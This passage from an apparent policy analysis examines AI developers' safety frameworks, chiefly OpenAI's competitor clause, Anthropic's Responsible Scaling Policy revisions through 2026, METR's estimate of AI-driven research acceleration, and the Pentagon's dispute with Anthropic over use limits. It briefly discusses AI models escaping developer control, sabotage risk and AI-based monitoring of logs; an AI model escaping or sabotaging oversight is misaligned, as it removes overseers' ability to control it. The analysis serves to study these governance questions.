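The framework also commits OpenAI to halting further development if a model reaches Critical capability. The pause lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it has a large say in when the pause ends.

The competitor clause applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area, on three conditions:

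- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

In April 2025, critics objected to a much shorter line. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as stating that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The full clause is stricter but also broader, because a model that a rival has developed but not released can trigger it. Outsiders can rarely see how a company protects an unreleased model, so rigorous confirmation would be difficult.

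The framework does not define rigorous confirmation, and nobody outside OpenAI has to agree that the company has achieved it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. If a rival's release has already created a danger, the group could accept weaker safeguards as part of an ordinary release decision. OpenAI might then never have to announce an adjustment or stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may redact or summarise it.

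OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* rated one of its models, Astra, Critical, the first model to receive that rating. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced a revision on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), eleven days after finding that Astra might be Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was also slowing some of its training. It cited Astra's abilities and a security incident as reasons for revising the framework, but did not cite its rivals' conduct.

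Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has no competitor clause. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI must add further safeguards before deploying it. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, but it promises to publish and justify material changes to this document by SB 53's deadline. The older framework, which makes an exception for rivals' conduct, remains in force, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

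### What other companies compare

Other companies' provisions are less explicit. The table shows them as of October 2025, based on the wording that Williams and colleagues quote. Companies have continued to revise their frameworks since then.

| Company | Earlier position | What the company compares | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No comparison in 2023 | Its safeguards with those of a rival that has an equally dangerous model | The safeguards it requires |
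| Google DeepMind | No comparison in 2024; a broad condition in February 2025 | Its model with public models that have weaker security | How strongly it protects its model weights |
| Meta | First framework in February 2025 | What could happen with and without its model | Whether the model counts as critical |
| Microsoft | First framework in February 2025 | Its model with available tools, including open-weight models | The capability level it assigns |
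| Amazon | First framework in February 2025 | Its model with public research and existing tools | Whether the model reaches a danger threshold |

Google DeepMind has narrowed its competitor clause. In February 2025 it said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, which could have made the whole framework conditional. It removed that line in September but kept a provision that lets it adjust security levels if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

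Comparison with rivals is easiest to defend for security, because a thief gains little by stealing a model's weights if an equally capable model is free to download. Williams and colleagues think the EU's code of practice permits comparisons with open models for security risks, but find it less clear on safety risks.

Meta needs no exception because its threshold already includes a comparison with other models. Its framework treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each have a model that could guide the same attack, the attackers could use either one, so on a literal reading neither model is critical. Williams and colleagues point out that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

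They also offer a legal analogy for this reasoning. A worker works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

Microsoft and Amazon both ask how much help a model gives beyond what people can already get. Microsoft explicitly counts open-weight models, which anyone can download, as part of what people can already get. Amazon's example is internet search, so its provision may not cover rivals' models.

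Of the five clauses in the table, only OpenAI's includes a promise to tell the public. It is also clearer who decides at OpenAI than at some of its rivals. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives, and one of its reviewers found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions.

xAI has a framework too, but Williams and colleagues do not list it among the companies that compare themselves with rivals. The institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking its danger thresholds to deployment decisions and no defined authority to make them. A company with so few binding rules hardly needs an exception.

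### How small increases add up

These provisions rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Some such comparison is hard to avoid because catastrophes are too rare to measure their total probability well. The result depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI, the tools of a particular year, the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline to judge whether a model gives novices dangerous help with biology, but it may consider what rivals are doing now when deciding how much protection the model needs.

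If each company measures the risk its model adds against a baseline that includes competitors' releases, the total risk can keep growing even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1 percent a year, and that a company may release a model if it raises the risk by no more than a tenth of its current level. Company A's model raises the risk to 1.1 percent, so it passes. Company B starts from that new level and raises the risk to 1.21 percent. Company C raises it to 1.33 percent and Company D to 1.46 percent. If each company then releases another model on the same terms, the risk reaches 2.14 percent, more than double the original, although all eight releases passed.

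If each release raises the current risk by a fraction d, an initial risk r becomes r(1 + d)ⁿ after n releases. With a fixed baseline, the limit in this example would stay at 1.1 percent, and Company B's release would already exceed it.

Williams and colleagues call this gradual increase a "boiling frog" dynamic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". The brief also describes a faster decline, in which one careless company weakens its safeguards and others follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage.

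OpenAI's clause partly guards against that faster decline, because it requires the company to stay more protective than its rival, though the margin can be small. If a rival blocked 60 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocked 99 percent, OpenAI could drop to 61 percent and still meet that requirement. The only other limit on such a large cut is that OpenAI must itself judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

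### What a company would have to know

To make that judgement, a company has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would leave overall risk about the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably do any of this.

Companies have difficulty assessing even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company assessing a competitor's model would know even less, and might have to rely on published test results that use different methods or exaggerate the model's abilities.

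Safeguards are also hard to observe from outside, because a company may keep them confidential and other firms cannot always detect them by using the model. A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards will wrongly conclude that it can lower its own, and competitive pressure makes both errors more tempting.

Even with perfect information, the effect on overall risk depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, a second poorly protected model adds risk unless attackers already know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain no advantage from combining the two. For accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, a second company that drops a safeguard exposes its own users to the danger, even if the first company has already dropped it.

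The argument is weakest for loss of control. A rival's failure to control its own systems gives OpenAI little reason to think weaker controls in its own laboratory would be harmless. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two independent models escapes is almost 2 percent, and the two might be more dangerous together. Yet OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement on the same terms as weapons and cyberattacks.

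These arguments rest on the text of the frameworks and on how the risks work. Williams and colleagues describe no case in which a company used its clause, so they cannot show how much risk such decisions have added. Outside checks might reveal more, but Bengio and colleagues report that external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited and that no standardised audits exist.

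### What reviewers found

Broader reviews have found the frameworks weak even apart from competitor clauses. Researchers scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among the twelve would have scored 54 percent. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young field, but the researchers also found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept them.

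The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index relies more on expert judgement. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew and decided how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

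The finding that four companies had weakened their pause pledges comes from the reviewers' written comments, and the institute attributes much of it to individual reviewers. One reviewer cited OpenAI's competitor clause as evidence of a retreat. The institute also reports judgements that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had retreated from its own. These comments are expert readings of the frameworks, and the institute did not publish a line-by-line comparison of successive versions alongside them.

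Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The criticism of OpenAI is accurate and easy to check against the framework. But the reviewers went too far in suggesting that all developers excuse themselves from applying their frameworks strictly when competitors do not follow similar practices. Williams and colleagues found comparisons with competitors at six of thirteen organisations, and some were only implicit.

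### Whether the exception is worth having

Supporters of competitor clauses can argue that if one company pauses alone, a less careful company may take the lead. In the 2013 race model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, so a losing team's precautions do not reduce it. Publishing a clause is also more honest than making an unconditional promise that the company expects to break, and publicly announcing that a rival has weak safeguards could prompt a government to act.

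None of the frameworks openly gives competitive disadvantage as a reason, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's stated reason is that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the danger when a rival is reckless. Google DeepMind similarly says that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

Critics can reply that the clause may release a company from its safeguards when they matter most, which is when several companies have dangerous models and some of those companies are careless. The promise is most binding while a company is alone at the frontier, because once a less careful rival catches up, the company can argue that its restraint no longer makes a difference. If developers are only months apart, that could happen before the safeguards have done much good.

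The disagreement depends on how much one company's restraint achieves. In Gan's model, restraint by a single lab achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, though that may not be enough to persuade the lab's investors. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a credible promise leads rivals to slow down, and a competitor clause weakens such a promise. Common rules would avoid much of the problem, and OpenAI's November 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a starting point for shared safety standards.

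### Emergency provisions or ordinary terms

Competitor clauses resemble ordinary business terms more than emergency powers. Anthropic's first policy reserved an exception for an "extreme emergency", but OpenAI's clause requires only that a rival have a dangerous model and weaker safeguards, which could be normal in a competitive industry. The clause has no time limit, and it does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival strengthens its own. OpenAI's framework does have a procedure for urgent cases, but it is meant to speed up the response when a risk of severe harm develops quickly.

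OpenAI did not justify the clause by claiming an emergency, either. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements. The framework's own explanation mentions more capable models, more frequent releases, a growing number of developers and lessons from experience, but no hostile state or limited time to act.

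The timing is also little evidence that political speeches produced these provisions. Google DeepMind added its broad condition on 4 February 2025 and Amazon published its framework on 10 February, both before Vance spoke in Paris on the 11th. So many frameworks appeared that month because of the Seoul deadline for publishing them. The comparisons with rivals may have spread partly because companies copied one another. OpenAI says in its framework that it drew on Meta's for some of its criteria, although it does not credit Meta with the competitor clause.

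This evidence suggests that competition, more than emergency framing, led companies to adopt the clauses. Framing could still affect how companies use them, because "rigorously confirm" and "meaningfully increase" leave room for judgement. An executive who believes that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe may accept weaker evidence that the rival is careless, or tolerate a larger increase in risk. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge publicly if it invokes its clause, which should help outsiders see whether it is relying on evidence about another company's safeguards or on a warning that a particular rival must not win.

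## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, except in an extreme emergency. It widened this exception, which concerned competitors, in 2024 and dropped the promise in February 2026. In November 2026 it announced that it had reached one of the policy's main danger thresholds, which was the first serious test of the revised policy.

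### The promise and its exception

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to build chemical or biological weapons. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

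The promise was vaguest for the most dangerous models, because Anthropic had not yet specified the safeguards it would wait for. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a case in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. This resembles the pattern securitization theorists describe: a threat to survival, little time left and a way out. The exception would have been hard to invoke, because an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have qualified.

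Version 2.0 (October 2024) made the exception much easier to meet. According to the text Williams and Freund quote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and a catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. In return, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

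Few readers would have noticed the change. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the most notable changes in version 2.0 but leaves out the wider exception. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

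Anthropic also loosened some of the details during this period. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum interval between rounds of testing to six months, after finishing one round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes, without mentioning a race or an emergency. For the last one, for example, it argued that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal one.

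### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It divides safety measures into those that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The recommendations include security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model's weights, which the company had previously presented as its own future standard.

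The new policy omits the "public commitment not to train or deploy", but an appendix still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of a large, top-tier research team in a sensitive field such as weapons or AI.

In one situation, Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

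Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if rivals did not match them. The new one begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic has to raise only if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals, as the last column of the table shows.

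| Version | Main promise | How rivals affect it | If evidence about rivals is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor | The promise to pause applies |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Exception if a rival reaches a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The promise to pause applies |
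| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay only in two situations | Anthropic must have a clear lead, or all relevant rivals must have strong safeguards | Anthropic has no duty to delay |

Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and explained how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

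Two weeks later, the new policy kept only a higher threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it no longer had to make an affirmative case for later models.

### What stayed in force and what was new

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, controls on who can get exemptions, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. Staff can still report possible violations anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures.

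Three additions were meant to make the company's decisions easier to examine:

- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of the overall risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. The reports cover some models that the company uses only internally. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps govern the company, must both approve the report.
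- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This lists public goals for security, safeguards, policy and the behaviour of models. Anthropic grades its own progress and describes the goals as "not hard commitments".
- **External review.** An independent expert must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

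The requirement for the trust's approval is stricter than anything in OpenAI's competitor clause, which lets the chief executive decide unless the board reverses the decision. But the trust approves a report explaining why Anthropic is going ahead, and even a good report does not make the model safer.

Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July. On its policy page, the company explains that version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix does not require it.

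### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. One was that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had become available by the time such studies finished. The company added safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

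Anthropic also blamed the political climate. It had hoped that governments would see the danger as models crossed thresholds and help coordinate a response. Instead, it wrote, policy had shifted towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", and safety had made little progress at the federal level.

The third reason was that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written the safety levels it had not yet defined to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

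The policy itself emphasizes competition more. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The 2013 race model supports this argument because it counts only the winner's precautions. Gan's model supports it less well because even one lab's restraint brings some benefit in that model. A lone pause would make the world less safe only if the loss of the careful company's research and influence outweighed that benefit.

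Anthropic also describes its old promise as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This is hard to reconcile with the exception in version 2, which depended on whether they would. The description makes the rewrite look like a bigger change in principle than it was, but it also supports people who had understood the promise as unconditional.

### Defenders and critics

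Holden Karnofsky, who gave the earlier example of an if-then commitment, led the work on version 3.0 and defended it at length. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledges that the biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. He stresses how much effort ASL-3 took and doubts that sufficient regulation is likely.

Anthropic's defenders also argue that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The company might assess its models more honestly under a policy that is less burdensome to apply.

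Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI but write in their own names, were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would have meant falling behind, or keep the promise and use the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise and explain why. They also welcome the Risk Reports, since no other frontier company explained its decisions in such a structured way.

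But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny, and keeping it would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model would have neither effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing similar reports. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

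Their reassurance rested partly on a belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. This is a weak defence of the company, because it suggests the promise was misleading from the start. Williams and Freund grant that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

Critics object mainly to that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence on Anthropic, but considers flexibility its basic design principle. The old text contains both the exception that defenders can cite, in a footnote, and the "public commitment" that critics can cite, in its summary. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the summary would have good reason to feel misled despite the footnote.

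### The threshold of November 2026

AI's growing role in AI research was the first serious test of the new policy. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, every other danger may arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

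Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold increase. At double the rate, the yearly increase would be 81-fold (9 × 9), because the gains multiply.

In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and too loosely worded. In August, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

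METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

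METR's staff also spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's main index of capability had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

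That estimate is close to the threshold but does not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR also compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy's baseline is progress without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping during that period, METR's comparison would understate AI's effect. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot investigate much further.

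Anthropic announced its own conclusion in a prospectus for selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the document. In the original, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it stated that it had now met the threshold, judging by its overall pace of improvement and by "what we expect from future models". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

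One day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it wrote that the model itself did not seem to meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because either expected progress or a finished model can meet the threshold. Acting on a forecast is cautious, since by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmarks, the research behind it is already done. But Anthropic did not publish the forecast, so outsiders cannot tell which models it had in mind or how soon it expected them.

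### What the policy required

Once Anthropic met the threshold, it was to carry out plans in five areas. It would fund ambitious security research. It would keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It would test its models systematically for harmful tendencies. Its internal testers would have to become better at defeating its safeguards than all the outsiders in its established reward programmes. It would also publish its findings in Risk Reports, subject to review by at least one independent expert.

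Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal for internal testers on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system for attacking its biological weapons safeguards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that on 19 October the company added a goal of publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

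The policy did not require a pause. Anthropic would have had to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors had contained the risk. It is unlikely to have either kind of evidence while several companies release comparable models and reveal little about their safeguards. It is unclear whether the policy even requires an external review. The requirement applies to reports on highly capable models, and Anthropic had found that the threshold was met without identifying a model that met it. The next Risk Report, due by February 2027, should show how Anthropic interprets this requirement.

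Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" when it announced its conclusion. On 30 November, it went further than the policy required. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it also delayed training. Amodei disclosed these steps in an essay in which he still called halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

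Anthropic paused for a reason close to the one behind the promise it had dropped nine months earlier. The pause is also evidence against Williams and Freund's expectation that the company would be unlikely to stop. But the pause was voluntary, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December, so it had not yet written the pause into its rules.

### Applying the five questions

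Anthropic hardly invoked an emergency in February 2026. It warned that the world would be less safe if careful companies fell behind, which concerns catastrophic risk, but it named no enemy and no deadline. It also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The exception in version 1 was much closer to emergency framing than the arguments for removing the promise were.

Anthropic named the commitment as an obstacle, arguing that pausing on its own could make the world less safe and that parts of the old policy might be impossible to carry out without collective action.

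Under the policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for carrying it out propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. There is no public record of what the directors discussed. They may have accepted the published argument or cared more about revenue.

There is no sign that anyone skipped the usual procedure. Anthropic published the new policy, together with its reasons, on the day it took effect. However, its policy page links to a marked-up comparison for each of the next three minor revisions but not for version 3.0, which changed far more.

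Competition would also explain the change, as Anthropic itself said. The ambiguous tests and unattainable security standards are plausible reasons too. The timing reflects less well on Anthropic, because it removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher just as it was struggling to show that its models were still below that threshold. Still, Anthropic was not simply giving up whatever cost it money, since in the same weeks it was refusing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model.

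The evidence that emergency framing suspended the pause commitment is weak, though it may have contributed indirectly. Other people's talk of a race with China could have helped turn the US government against regulation, and Anthropic cited that political climate as a reason for no longer promising to act alone. But governments also resist regulation for ordinary economic reasons, and Anthropic mentioned competitiveness and growth, not national survival.

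### An open revision or a permanent exception

On one reading, Anthropic revised a promise that it had come to think was unwise. It gave its reasons publicly, kept its existing safeguards and accepted new reporting duties. It also acted before it had to choose between pausing and using the old policy's exception, so readers could judge the argument when no particular model's release depended on it.

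On the other reading, the exception became the default. In 2023 Anthropic could set its safeguards aside only if a reckless actor was about to cause a catastrophe. In 2024 it could do so if a rival had weaker safeguards. Since 2026 Anthropic has assumed under the policy that rivals may be careless, and it has to delay only when it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that its rivals are careful.

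Anthropic made the change openly, as a revision, but its effect is better described as a permanent exception. The strongest evidence for this is Anthropic's own statement that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. To use the exception in version 2, Anthropic would have had to identify a rival that was reaching a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and then press the government to act. The revision gave Anthropic the benefit of the exception without requiring it to show that any rival met the condition.

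The events of November give some support to the argument about incentives. Anthropic declared a major threshold met on the basis of a forecast, and it might have been slower to do so if the declaration had obliged it to stop. But the public and private versions of the August report differed, which suggests that lower stakes had not made the company fully candid. The voluntary pause shows that Anthropic can hold back without having promised to, but it can also resume general release whenever it likes, without showing that its safeguards have caught up.

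## Cases where governments withdrew reviews or overrode limits on use

In the weeks when Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, the Pentagon wanted it to drop another commitment, its remaining limits on military use. When Anthropic refused, officials excluded it under a law that lets them act immediately in urgent cases. No other dispute over an AI safety commitment has come as close to involving a formal emergency power.

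### The limits and the demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which Claude could select a target and launch a strike by itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

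The limits caused no trouble for two years. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about a new platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the limits with a term allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term into every contract for AI services.

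Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a surveillance programme could be legal simply because Congress has not yet considered it, so a government promise to obey the law would not replace Anthropic's limit.

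The Pentagon's case rests on who should decide how the military uses AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. An elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights. But the Pentagon could have avoided the uncertainty by buying from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

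On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

### How the legal threats work

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It allows the president to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. A steelmaker, for example, may have to supply the army before its regular customers.

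It is less clear that the government could use the Act to remove a supplier's conditions. The regulations for priority orders ordinarily let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were terms of sale, and that a model retrained to ignore its safeguards would be a different product. The government could have replied that the Act would be useless if suppliers could write their own exceptions. No court had to settle this, because Hegseth chose the other threat.

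A supply chain risk designation excludes a supplier from government technology. Hegseth relied on two laws, so two courts heard the dispute.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on military technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
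| Scope of the exclusion | Sensitive national security systems | Contracts and subcontracts for the agency's work |
| Required findings | The exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Main check | Officials assess the risk and explain to Congress which milder measures they considered | The agency notifies the supplier and lets it respond |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

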